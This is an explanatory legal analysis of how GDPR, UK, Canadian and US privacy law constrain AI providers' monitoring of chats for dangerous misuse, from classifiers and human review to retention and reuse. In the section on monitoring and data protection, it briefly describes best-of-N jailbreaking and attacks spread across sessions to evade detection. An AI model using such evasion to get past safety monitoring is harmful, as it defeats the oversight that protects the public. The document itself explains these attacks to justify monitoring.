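# User privacy law and the monitoring of AI conversations for dangerous misuse

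## How misuse monitoring works and which privacy rules apply to it

Misuse monitoring means checking conversations with AI systems for signs of dangerous or prohibited use. Providers, the companies that run AI models and offer them to the public or to businesses, use automated scans and human reviewers to find the few users who seek help with weapons, hacking or attacks on people. Most of the conversations they check are ordinary, and some of these contain things that people tell hardly anyone else. Data protection law, which governs how organisations collect, use and keep information about people, applies to this monitoring from the first automated scan.

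### One conversation, from the prompt to the police

In an invented case, a man in Ghent with a free consumer account asks a chatbot to help him write a letter of complaint to his former employer. He names his old manager and mentions his treatment for depression. Later that evening he asks when the office car park usually empties, and then how much of a common pesticide would make an adult seriously ill.

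By then a classifier, a model that scores text for a category of harm, has run on every message. It gives the letter a score near zero and the pesticide question a higher one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. If a message's classifier score passes a set threshold, the system flags the conversation, marking that it may involve misuse.

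Whether the man gets an answer is a separate matter. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning help that could enable violence, and to answer neutral questions without operational detail. In this case, the model might explain in general terms why the pesticide is poisonous without giving a dose. A real-time classifier can also block an answer before it reaches the screen. Monitoring continues after a refusal or a block, because the provider can still learn something about a person from a failed attempt.

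According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses, along with data derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

A person may then read the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because, the company says, automated systems can pick up a signal but miss the intent behind it. This is sensible, but it reduces the user's privacy. To find out whether the pesticide question came from a poisoner, a crime writer or a worried parent, the reviewer will probably also read the letter, including the manager's name and the mention of depression. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer investigation.

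If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. The user can appeal. Such a ban works only if the provider keeps information that identifies the user after the account is closed.

The last stage is referral to the police, which the provider makes voluntarily rather than in response to a legal demand. OpenAI refers a case when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It applies these criteria flexibly because a person planning violence may never state the target, means and timing in one chat. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, people publicly disputed how low the threshold for referral should be.

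Providers look for other kinds of misuse besides planned violence, and the signs differ for each. With biological and chemical weapons, they worry about a user who collects steps towards making or spreading an agent, often by asking questions that a student could also ask. Cyberattacks are even harder to distinguish from legitimate work, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Child sexual abuse material is easier to identify, because the content itself is illegal and a scan can find it in a single image. Fraud, such as writing scam messages in bulk, tends to show more in the volume and repetition of messages than in any single one.

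### Personal data, controllers and processors

The man lives in Belgium, so the law that matters most is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to companies with no office in the European Union, such as a chatbot company in California, if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor how people behave there.

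The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, so data without a name can still be personal data. The letter is personal data about both the man and his manager, who may never have used a chatbot and has no account from which to object. Once the provider ties the classifier's score to the man's account, the score is also personal data about him.

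Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining, disclosing and erasing it. The definition applies "whether or not by automated means", so a provider cannot argue that a scan falls outside the law because no human saw the text. A classifier that estimates whether a user is likely to be violent also comes close to what the GDPR calls profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as a person's reliability or behaviour. The regulation does not cover what the man does for purely personal purposes, or what the police do with data to prevent or investigate crime, which other rules cover, but the provider has no such exemption.

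Responsibility is split between the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a consumer chatbot, the provider is clearly the controller. If the man had instead typed the same words into an assistant that his new employer built on a provider's API, the interface through which other software calls a model, the employer would normally be the controller and the provider its processor. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company as the processor for its own API, while on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to models, Amazon is the processor.

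Misuse monitoring is hard to fit into this division, because the provider monitors to enforce its own rules. Under the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, a processor that starts to set its own purposes counts as a controller for that part of the processing. In its commentary on the draft guidelines, the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted that only controllers may decide which data to process, for how long, and who has access. A provider makes all three decisions when it keeps business prompts for a month and lets its own reviewers open the flagged ones. It could argue that it is still a processor, because the customer agreed to the monitoring by contract and a processor has some discretion over how to serve the customer's interests. That argument has some force where the monitoring protects the customer, for instance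 against a stolen access key, but much less where the provider is investigating the customer's own users. Contract wording helps to identify the controller but does not always decide the matter. A provider also cannot escape controller status just by not looking at the data, because a body can be a controller without having access to it.

### The principles and the stages they constrain

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles. All of them apply at every stage, but each presses hardest at a particular point.

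| Principle | What it requires | Stage it constrains most | What the provider has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | A legal basis, one of six listed grounds, for every use | The classifier's scan | Scanning people whom nobody suspects |
| Transparency | Openness towards people about the use of their data | The start, before the user writes | How much to disclose about detection |
| Purpose limitation | No further use incompatible with the stated purpose | Reuse of the log; police referral | Turning a conversation into evidence or training material |
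| Data minimisation | Only the data that the purpose needs | Human review; the linking of accounts | Reading the whole conversation and not just the flagged message |
| Storage limitation | Identifiable data for no longer than the purpose needs | The record | Keeping conversations that raised no flag |

The transparency principle is awkward to apply to misuse monitoring. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* says that organisations should tell people how far they will process their data, in plain language that is easy to find and understand. A provider can easily tell users that it scans conversations and that staff may read some of them, but publishing its thresholds and trigger phrases would help misusers avoid detection.

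Article 5 also imposes duties of accuracy, security and accountability. The controller must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data, which may include a false flag on the man's account. The security principle concerns who can access the log. Accountability makes the controller responsible for complying with the other principles and for being able to show that it does. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, and a user does not have to show that keeping the letter was unnecessary.

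### Consumer accounts, business access and zero data retention

How much monitoring a provider can do depends heavily on the type of account. Providers already store consumer chats so that users can return to them, and monitoring of these accounts relies largely on those stored chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the visible history immediately and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days, but chats that its safety systems flag as violations can remain for years.

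A company that calls a model through the API often keeps the conversation in its own software and doesn't need the provider to keep a copy. By default, OpenAI still generates abuse-monitoring logs for API use and holds them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. OpenAI lists almost no other storage for the API's standard chat interface. Misuse detection is therefore almost the only reason it keeps the text, and the case for storing it depends on the case for monitoring. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a similar 30-day limit for API traffic, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and meeting legal duties.

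Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a contract setting under which the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. Customers have to apply for it, and hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to do so. Anthropic may still store text under ZDR to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the classifier results. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material on arrival and keeps suspect images for manual review, regardless of the customer's setting. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. In exchange for ZDR, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules.

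ZDR limits storage and the human reading that depends on it, but automated scanning continues. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers who have ZDR. The same policy restricts ZDR for the most capable systems. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required at least 30 days' retention for the models it designates as covered, including Claude Fable 5.2. It offers eligible customers a temporary return to ZDR while it introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

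Consumers cannot get zero data retention (ZDR) from Anthropic. A man in Ghent who writes about his depression at home therefore has less protection against storage than he would using a tool at work, if his employer has negotiated ZDR.

### Four kinds of privacy law

The EU requires a justification before any processing of personal data starts, in every sector. It is now revising that model. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with keys held separately. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. Article 5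 of the UK GDPR still opens with the same principles in slightly different words, so a provider faces similar questions in the UK and the EU, but the regulators are different and may reach different answers.

Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector, PIPEDA, relies mainly on consent and a list of exceptions to it. A government bill, C-36, would replace that law. It would also create a regulator with the power to fine, according to *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (Stan, 2026). *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) puts the top penalty at 3% of a company's global revenue. In September the bill was still waiting for Parliament's autumn session.

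The United States has no general federal privacy statute. State laws, rules for single sectors such as health care, and consumer protection law provide some of the coverage that one would. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) counted 22 states with privacy laws and described a fight in the House of Representatives in June over the SECURE Data Act, which would set the first nationwide privacy framework for consumers. Supporters wanted a single standard to replace the differing state laws, while critics feared that the bill would weaken the stronger ones. In Europe, a provider must be able to name its legal ground for scanning conversations before it starts. In much of the United States, it may scan without doing so, provided that it does not mislead users and that no specific law forbids it.

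### Where monitoring and data protection collide

Monitoring works better when providers collect more data, keep it longer and link it across accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each may look like a clumsy question that the model rightly refused, but the attack is unmistakable when the requests are viewed together. Espionage and data extortion campaigns are also spread over many requests. Finding such patterns, which is called cross-session detection, is impossible if the provider deletes each conversation as it ends. OpenAI also argues that a harmless-looking message can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several.

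Both companies have an interest in the conclusion, but outside researchers have reached a similar one. In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that no improvement to a model will make it immune to attack. They argue that operators should therefore expect failures and keep audit logs that let them detect and reconstruct what happened. They list repeated attempts to get around a refusal as one sign of misuse, which operators can recognize only if they have a record of earlier attempts.

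The reasoning is sound, but it supports keeping conversations for some time more firmly than it supports any particular period. Anthropic gives examples of attack types but doesn't say how many cases 30 days of stored text revealed that a shorter period would have missed. Attacks also vary in length, from an automated best-of-N attack that could be over within hours to a slow espionage campaign that might last more than 30 days.

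Data protection law does not prohibit a provider from collecting large amounts of conversation text, keeping it for a long time, or linking one account to another, but it requires a separate justification for each. Justifying these practices is difficult because the need for them comes from a small number of attackers, while most of the stored text comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and the provider cannot know in advance which users are attackers.

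## The legal basis for scanning conversations and the limits on reusing them

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases, and a provider needs at least one of them before it starts scanning messages. A private company running its own chatbot does not exercise official authority, so it cannot use the basis for public tasks, and it can rely on legal obligation only where a specific law requires the scan. The remaining bases are consent, contract, vital interests and legitimate interests.

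### Why consent, contract and vital interests cover so little

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. Someone planning an attack would refuse it, or withdraw it before asking anything that might reveal the plan. A provider could make consent a condition of using the chatbot, but a regulator would probably treat that consent as invalid because a user who must agree or leave has little free choice. The man in Ghent also can't consent on behalf of the manager he names in his letter. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, observes that companies still rely on consent almost by reflex, although it is hard to obtain and they can lose it at any time.

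Providers would struggle to justify scanning as part of performing their contract with users, even though users accept terms forbidding weapons development. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 case about Facebook linking users' accounts to data from other websites and apps, the Court of Justice of the EU held that processing must be objectively indispensable to the main thing the contract promises. Mentioning it in the terms is not enough. A chatbot can write a letter of complaint without scanning the conversation for signs of misuse. A provider might answer that it would never offer such a capable model without monitoring, but that explains why it wants to scan without making scanning indispensable to writing the letter.

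The vital interests basis, which covers processing that protects someone's life, could apply in an emergency where a provider learns that a particular user is about to kill somebody, but not to the scan of millions of conversations that revealed the threat. Under Recital 46 of the GDPR, a provider should rely on this basis to protect another person's life only when the processing manifestly has no other basis. In *Meta*, the Court also refused to let a commercial social network rely on it in an abstract and preventive way.

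### The legitimate interests test

Misuse monitoring therefore has to rest mainly on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the board adopted in final form on 10 November, set out three conditions for relying on this basis, all of which must be met. The controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not take precedence. The controller should assess and document these conditions before the processing starts. The EDPB adds that legitimate interests are neither a last resort nor an easy option for companies that find the other bases too strict.

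An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly articulated and present at the time of the processing. In *KNLTB* (C-621/22, 2024), the Dutch lawn tennis association had sold members' details to sponsors, including a gambling company. The Court accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to law. A provider therefore doesn't need a statute that approves monitoring.

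Clarity is harder to achieve. The EDPB's 2024 consultation draft of the same guidelines gives the example of a neighbourhood group that wants cameras "for the greater good of society", which the EDPB considers too vague because the group has named no safety problem. A provider that scans chats "for safety" is too vague in the same way. The draft also distinguishes the interests of the controller or specific third parties from those of the general public, which are mainly for bodies with a legal duty to protect them. Stopping a biological attack benefits everyone, so the provider has to state its own interest, which is that it doesn't want customers to kill people with its product and may be liable if they do. The EDPB accepts that a service provider can have a legitimate business interest in preventing customers from misusing its service, which is about as close as the draft comes to addressing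 misuse monitoring.

In *Meta*, however, the Court held that a commercial company does not, in principle, have a legitimate interest in collecting and sharing data so that the police can detect and prosecute crime. A provider could therefore have a sound basis for running a classifier to keep its own product from doing harm, but a poor one for running the same classifier to supply the police with data.

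Two recitals of the GDPR, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, help justify scanning for particular kinds of misuse. Recital 47 recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud, which fits a scan for bulk scam messages. But the EDPB expects the controller to specify the type of fraud, and considers a general reference to "combating fraud" in a privacy policy insufficient. Recital 49 covers network and information security, and its examples include malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. It fits a provider looking for stolen access keys or attacks on its own systems, but fits less well when a user asks for malware to use against somebody else, because the provider's own network is not in danger. Neither recital mentions weapons or planned violence, so a provider has to justify scanning for those under the general test.

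The provider must show that scanning is necessary, meaning that it could not reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by less intrusive means. In *KNLTB*, the Court pointed out that the tennis association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. Asking first would not work for misuse monitoring, because the people the provider most needs to detect would refuse. The Court's reasoning still matters for how the scan is designed, such as whether the classifier needs the user's name or all of their earlier chats.

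Balancing is the last step, and PPC Land reports that most of the controllers in an EDPB digest of legitimate interest cases went wrong at this step. The EDPB asks how sensitive the data are, how many people the processing affects, what may happen to them, and what they could reasonably expect. Neither a sentence in the privacy notice nor common practice in the sector creates that expectation by itself. Controllers must also consider the chilling effect of continuous monitoring. The draft repeats an older warning from European regulators that security tools which inspect the content of communications can count heavily against the company using them.

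The final guidelines are somewhat more favorable to controllers. In the draft, the EDPB refused to treat a safeguard as a mitigating measure if the GDPR already required it. According to Wery, the final version counts both those safeguards and the benefits of the processing in the balancing test. A provider can now cite its access controls and deletion rules, even though most of them were already mandatory. In Wery's view, it is still unclear how far a regulator may replace a controller's judgment with its own view of the same facts.

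Outside the AI field, the EDPB has already accepted that voluntary scanning can be lawful. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, covers companies that look for illegal content on their own initiative. DOT Europe, an industry group, noted that the EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines on the DSA named legitimate interests as the most appropriate legal basis for this. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the same passages because they stress the error rates of machine-learning moderation and the risks to people when companies apply it at scale. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) says it changed the final text to acknowledge that detecting illegal content often requires personal data. Whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary is a separate question. The guidelines also concern illegal content, whereas much of what a misuse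 classifier looks for, such as a question about a poison, is legal to write.

### Two scans put through the test

Suppose a provider scans every chat with a biological weapons classifier that looks only for requests that would help someone make, enhance or spread a dangerous pathogen. The provider's interest in finding these requests is specific and lawful. It is also present, even if no user has yet carried out such an attack. In a 2019 case about cameras in a Romanian apartment block, the Court said that a security interest must not be hypothetical, but that owners do not always have to wait for a breach.

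The provider has to explain why it is necessary to scan people whom nobody suspects. The model's refusals are not enough, because they sometimes fail and do nothing about a user who keeps trying. Complaints cannot replace scanning, because no victim or bystander sees the conversation. Nor can the provider scan only suspicious accounts, because it has no way of identifying them without looking. Scanning everyone therefore seems defensible, but strict necessity also limits how the provider does it. A small filter can score each message in memory and discard the result when the score is low, so that only the remaining messages need a larger model or a longer look. Keeping the text of every unflagged chat requires a further justification.

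The risk of an attack that could kill a very large number of people has to be weighed against the intrusion on users. For nearly all of them, the intrusion is that a machine reads text the provider's servers process anyway. The rest of the burden falls on people whom the classifier flags by mistake. If it is wrong once in 10,000 conversations, it will produce a thousand false flags in ten million innocent ones, many presumably on students and laboratory staff. What happens to those people matters more than the scan. The provider has a good case if a trained reviewer checks the flag before anyone loses an account and nobody uses the text for anything else, but a much weaker one, even with the same classifier, if a flag leads straight to a ban and a permanent mark.

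A provider that scans for "concerning" opinions may fail the first condition, for the same reason as the neighbourhood group's cameras. "Concerning" doesn't identify a danger, and holding a lawful opinion is not misuse of a service in any ordinary sense. The provider could improve its position by naming a purpose, such as preventing extremist violence, but it would then have to show that it needs to know people's opinions to find the people who are violent. Very few of the many people with harsh political views attack anybody, so a classifier for threats and attack planning would be less intrusive and quite possibly more accurate.

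The balance also looks worse because the data concern political and religious beliefs, and the scan interferes directly with freedom of thought and expression. Users can work out that they shouldn't ask how to spread anthrax, but not which opinions a company will find concerning. Cautious users will therefore stop discussing politics altogether, including those who only want to understand an extremist relative. Any realistic version of this scan seems very unlikely to pass.

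A classifier for planned violence is harder to place. An attacker may not set out a whole plan in one chat, so a provider has a reason to score grievances as well as explicit plans. In the Ghent case, the pesticide question is weak evidence by itself. The man's resentment of his manager and his interest in the car park strengthen it, and a classifier that combines all three may well be more accurate. But that classifier also evaluates how he feels about his former employer, and perhaps his depression. A provider should be able to show that each additional signal improves detection enough to justify the intrusion. Without that evidence, a scan for planned violence can gradually expand to flag people who are only angry.

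If the provider relies on legitimate interests, users also have a right to object under Article 21. The provider may continue scanning if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the user's interests. It could probably do this for the biological weapons classifier, because letting users opt out would cause the scan to miss the people it is meant to detect.

### Health, beliefs and sexuality in ordinary chats

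Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among them. The EDPB points out that a controller relying on Article 6(1)(f) for such data must satisfy both articles.

The exceptions are poorly suited to misuse monitoring. Explicit consent has all the problems of ordinary consent. The exception for vital interests applies only where the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public does not cover private chats. Processing for reasons of substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards, so a provider cannot rely on that exception unless such a law exists.

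On a strict reading, Article 9 would then cover nearly every scan. In *Meta*, the Court held that a set of data collected as a block is sensitive as a whole if it contains a single sensitive item that the company cannot separate at the time of collection. It does not matter whether the company wants to learn the sensitive fact, or whether the fact is true. The man's mention of his treatment for depression would bring his whole conversation under Article 9, even though a weapons classifier has little to do with health. The problem with this reading is that it would also prohibit a spam filter from reading sensitive emails and the chatbot from processing the word "depression" to write the letter.

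A narrower reading depends on what the controller does with the data. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB said that footage showing a person in a wheelchair is not automatically health data, but becomes so if the operator uses it to infer something about health. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case, the Court applied the prohibition to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant after somebody asked them to remove a link. Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* reports that the EDPB now accepts that this ruling may cover sensitive data that developers collect incidentally when they scrape the web, though without a general exemption. A provider could argue that it has even less control over what users type.

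That argument has limits. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in late 2025, the Court required the operator of a Romanian marketplace website to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The case concerned a false and humiliating sexual advertisement. A private chat does not reach the public as an advertisement does, but the Court was clearly willing to impose duties in advance on a company that had not written the content. In the DSA consultation, one respondent told the EDPB that applying Article 9 to incidental data could hinder the removal of harmful material. The EDPB recognised content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest in connection with users' notices of illegal content. A provider might want to rely on that recognition under Article 9, but it would still need a law that meets the exception's requirements.

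The strict reading is closer to the Court's wording, though the narrow one is more practical. Under either reading, Article 9 applies to classifiers that look for sensitive information. A scan for political opinions infers beliefs, and a scan for suicide risk infers something about the user's mental health. Many users may welcome a scan for suicide risk, but it is harder to justify legally than a scan for nerve agents.

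### Whether a flag is data about a crime

Article 10 allows the processing of personal data "relating to criminal convictions and offences" only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. If a flag for suspected weapons development is data of this kind, a provider cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process it.

The argument for reading Article 10 broadly is that suspicion can harm a person as much as a conviction. In *GC and Others*, the Court treated information about criminal proceedings as offence data even where those proceedings did not establish an offence. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 settles the point there by extending Article 10 to alleged offences.

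However, a classifier score is an estimate about a piece of text, not an allegation that someone committed an offence. Most flagged prompts break the provider's terms but not the criminal law. For example, it is not a crime to ask how much pesticide makes an adult ill. Dutch courts have taken a middle position and looked for concrete facts strong enough to support a finding that an offence took place, which is more than a reasonable suspicion.

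The Dutch approach makes sense for a monitoring system because the record changes in character as a case develops. An automatic score of 0.7 for "chemical weapons" is weak evidence. Once a reviewer writes that the user tried to obtain a precursor for a nerve agent, the file contains an accusation of a crime, even if the provider calls it a "policy violation". Whether the provider may keep it then depends on national law. Belgium's 2018 data protection act, for example, lets companies process data about offences to the extent needed to manage their own disputes. That might cover an appeal against a ban, but it is unlikely to cover a permanent register of suspects.

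### Reusing flagged conversations

Flagged chats can be useful to a provider beyond the case they were flagged for, but purpose limitation restricts how the provider may reuse them. If the user has not consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the provider to assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. The assessment considers the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

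| Reuse of flagged chats | Link with misuse monitoring | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training misuse classifiers | Close | Sensitive text; innocent people among the flags | Often compatible, with strong safeguards |
| Training general models | Weak | The model may reproduce the text; users would not expect it | Doubtful without a separate basis |
| Safety research | Varies | Telling research from product development | Compatible if it is genuine research with safeguards |
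| Advertising | None | Exploits what people wrote in confidence | Incompatible |

A provider that wants to train a classifier on users' chats can draw on *Digi* (C-77/21), a 2022 case in which a Hungarian internet company had copied customer data into a test database after a server fault. The Court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purpose for which data was collected and the purpose for which it is reused. It thought that testing and correcting errors in a customer system could have such a link. Using misjudged chats to correct a classifier is similar. The provider still has to consider whether synthetic examples would work as well. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which concern another kind of training, list synthetic data among the options to consider before collecting real data.

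Improving a general model is much less closely related to catching attackers. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text on an EU website, gives the example of a customer support system fine-tuned on earlier customer conversations. The organisation needs either the customers' consent or a suitable basis for further processing under Article 6(4). Flagged chats are a worse source of training data than routine support conversations, because much of their content is what users would least like a model to repeat.

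Article 5 treats further processing for scientific research as compatible if the controller applies safeguards, and the GDPR's concept of research is broad enough to include privately funded work. A study of how attackers divide a forbidden request between accounts would probably qualify, but an ordinary product test would not, even if the controller called it research. Reuse for advertising is the easiest to rule out. In *Meta*, the Court found that even users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect personalised advertising based on their data without consent, and they would have even less reason to expect advertising based on a safety log. For online platforms, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that the DSA's ban on advertising based on profiling with special categories of data applies even if the platform has a legal basis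 and an Article 9 exception.

A provider can avoid the compatibility test by announcing several purposes at the outset, such as monitoring and model training. The EDPB notes that each purpose then needs its own legal basis, so a strong case for monitoring does not by itself justify training.

### When a business provider monitors for itself

Under Article 28(10), a provider that handles a business customer's data as a processor becomes a controller if it sets its own purposes for using the data. Providers try to avoid this by defining monitoring in their contracts as part of the service. The February 2024 version of OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) lets the company process data only on the customer's behalf, in order to provide and support its services, and lists "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" as part of that.

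The actual monitoring has to match this drafting. It is hard to believe that the provider acts on the customer's instructions when it writes the rules itself, applies them to every customer, and would continue even if this customer withdrew the instruction.

If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis, must inform people it may have no direct contact with, and has to answer their requests. In the same addendum, OpenAI promises not to answer such requests without the customer's written authorisation, which is appropriate only for a processor. The customer would also have a problem, because it would be disclosing its clients' words to another company for that company's purposes. This could be decisive for a hospital, because patient notes fall under Article 9 and the hospital would need an exception that permits the disclosure.

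A contract can instead name the provider as an independent controller for misuse monitoring and as a processor for everything else. This is more accurate where the provider sets the rules, and it makes clear to the customer's users whom they can complain to. It also makes visible the Article 9 difficulty that the processor wording obscures, so customers with sensitive data have a reason to resist it.

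### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a seventh legal basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which has been in force since 5 February 2026. It covers a closed list of purposes, including detecting, investigating or preventing crime, and safeguarding children and adults at risk. A private company that relies on it must still show that the processing is necessary, but does not have to weigh its interest against the individual's, as the ordinary legitimate interests test requires. Under a related list, further processing for crime prevention and safeguarding counts as compatible with the original purpose.

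In the UK, a provider can therefore defend a biological weapons classifier without the balancing exercise. The new basis does little to justify scanning for "concerning" opinions, because lawful opinions are not crimes and the provider would still struggle to prove necessity. The UK's versions of Articles 9 and 10 still apply, although the Data Protection Act 2018 has conditions, which many EU countries lack, for processing data to prevent unlawful acts and for safeguarding. Network security remains an ordinary legitimate interest that requires balancing. A provider that runs one classifier for all of Europe will also have to meet the EU's test.

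The EU may change its own rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted the GDPR to recognise developing and operating AI systems as a legitimate interest, subject to necessity and the rights of the people concerned. Developers would also have had to keep special categories of data out of AI datasets as far as possible. Because a classifier is an AI system, a provider could have invoked the legitimate-interest clause for misuse monitoring, but it would still have had to pass the necessity and balancing tests. An accompanying exception for special categories that remain in AI data despite such efforts would have helped providers more, since monitoring is most open to legal challenge under Article 9.

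The member states objected to much of this. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first Council compromise that removed several of the changes to the GDPR, but described the AI provisions as unresolved. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a later text, dated 21 May, deleted the legitimate interest clause for AI. Negotiations with the European Parliament have not yet begun, so in early December 2026 a provider scanning chats in the EU has to justify the scanning under Articles 6, 9 and 10 of the GDPR as they stand.

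## Other laws that forbid or require scanning

A scan that passes the GDPR's tests can still break the laws on wiretapping and confidential communications, which are older and in some ways stricter. Other laws appear to require more monitoring from providers. If one of them clearly required a provider to scan, the provider could rely on that requirement instead of the balancing test for legitimate interests.

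### Confidentiality in the EU when a machine answers

Article 5(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting their communications. The main exceptions are the users' consent and national laws that serve purposes such as fighting crime. Legitimate interests are not an exception. If the rule covered chatbots, a provider would need consent or a specific law before running a classifier over users' messages, and most misuse monitoring in Europe would be unlawful.

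Whether the EU's confidentiality rule covers AI chat services depends on a definition in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), the EU's telecoms code. Since December 2020, the rule has applied to "interpersonal communications services" as well as to telephone and internet access companies. Such a service lets a finite number of people exchange information directly and interactively, and those who start or join the exchange choose who receives it. Email and WhatsApp clearly qualify.

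The better reading is that an ordinary chat with a model falls outside the rule. The chat is interactive, but only one person takes part, because a model is not a person in law and the man in Ghent is not using the chatbot to reach anybody. A recital to the code also excludes websites and exchanges between machines. The same recital offers an argument for the opposite view, because it includes communications with companies if a human being is involved on at least one side, as one is in every chat. But that passage seems meant for a customer who writes to a company over somebody else's service. Even if the man were writing to the provider, the provider would be the recipient of his message, not an eavesdropper.

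Since late 2025, ChatGPT has offered group chats, in which several people write to each other as well as to the model. For those people it works as a messaging service. The provider could point to the code's exception for a minor feature that is inseparable from another service, but this argument weakens as more people use group chats to talk to friends. The same classifier could therefore be lawful in a chat between one person and the model but unlawful in a group chat.

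EDRi complains in *Europe’s cookie law is really a law about surveillance* that the directive's scope has never matched the way people use digital services. Chatbots are a good example. The directive protects a text message to a friend about dinner, but probably not what the man tells a chatbot about his depression. (Its separate rule on access to information on a person's device would matter if a provider moved the scan to the user's phone.)

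### The exemption for child abuse material

The EU has already had to decide how much scanning to allow on services that the confidentiality rule does cover. Some messaging and webmail companies had long searched their users' messages for child sexual abuse material, and until December 2020 only data protection law governed this. The telecoms code then brought those companies under the ePrivacy Directive, which left their scanning without a legal basis. Regulation 2021/1232 restored that basis by temporarily exempting the companies from the confidentiality rule for this purpose only. The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, but it was still being negotiated in 2024, when the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

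In December 2025 the Commission asked for a two-year extension. The European Parliament would agree to extend only until August 2027, and on narrower terms. According to its press release *Child sexual abuse online*, it wanted companies to look only for material already identified or flagged, and to target users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected. Talks with the member states failed. On 26 March 2026, Parliament announced that it had rejected the extension that day by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's head, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about losing this material in criminal investigations.

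The exemption expired after 3 April, leaving none at EU level for almost four months. The member states then revived it through an urgent procedure, adopting their position on 2 July. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that Parliament amended this position a week later to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records that the member states approved the amendments on 23 July. The new exemption, Regulation 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028.

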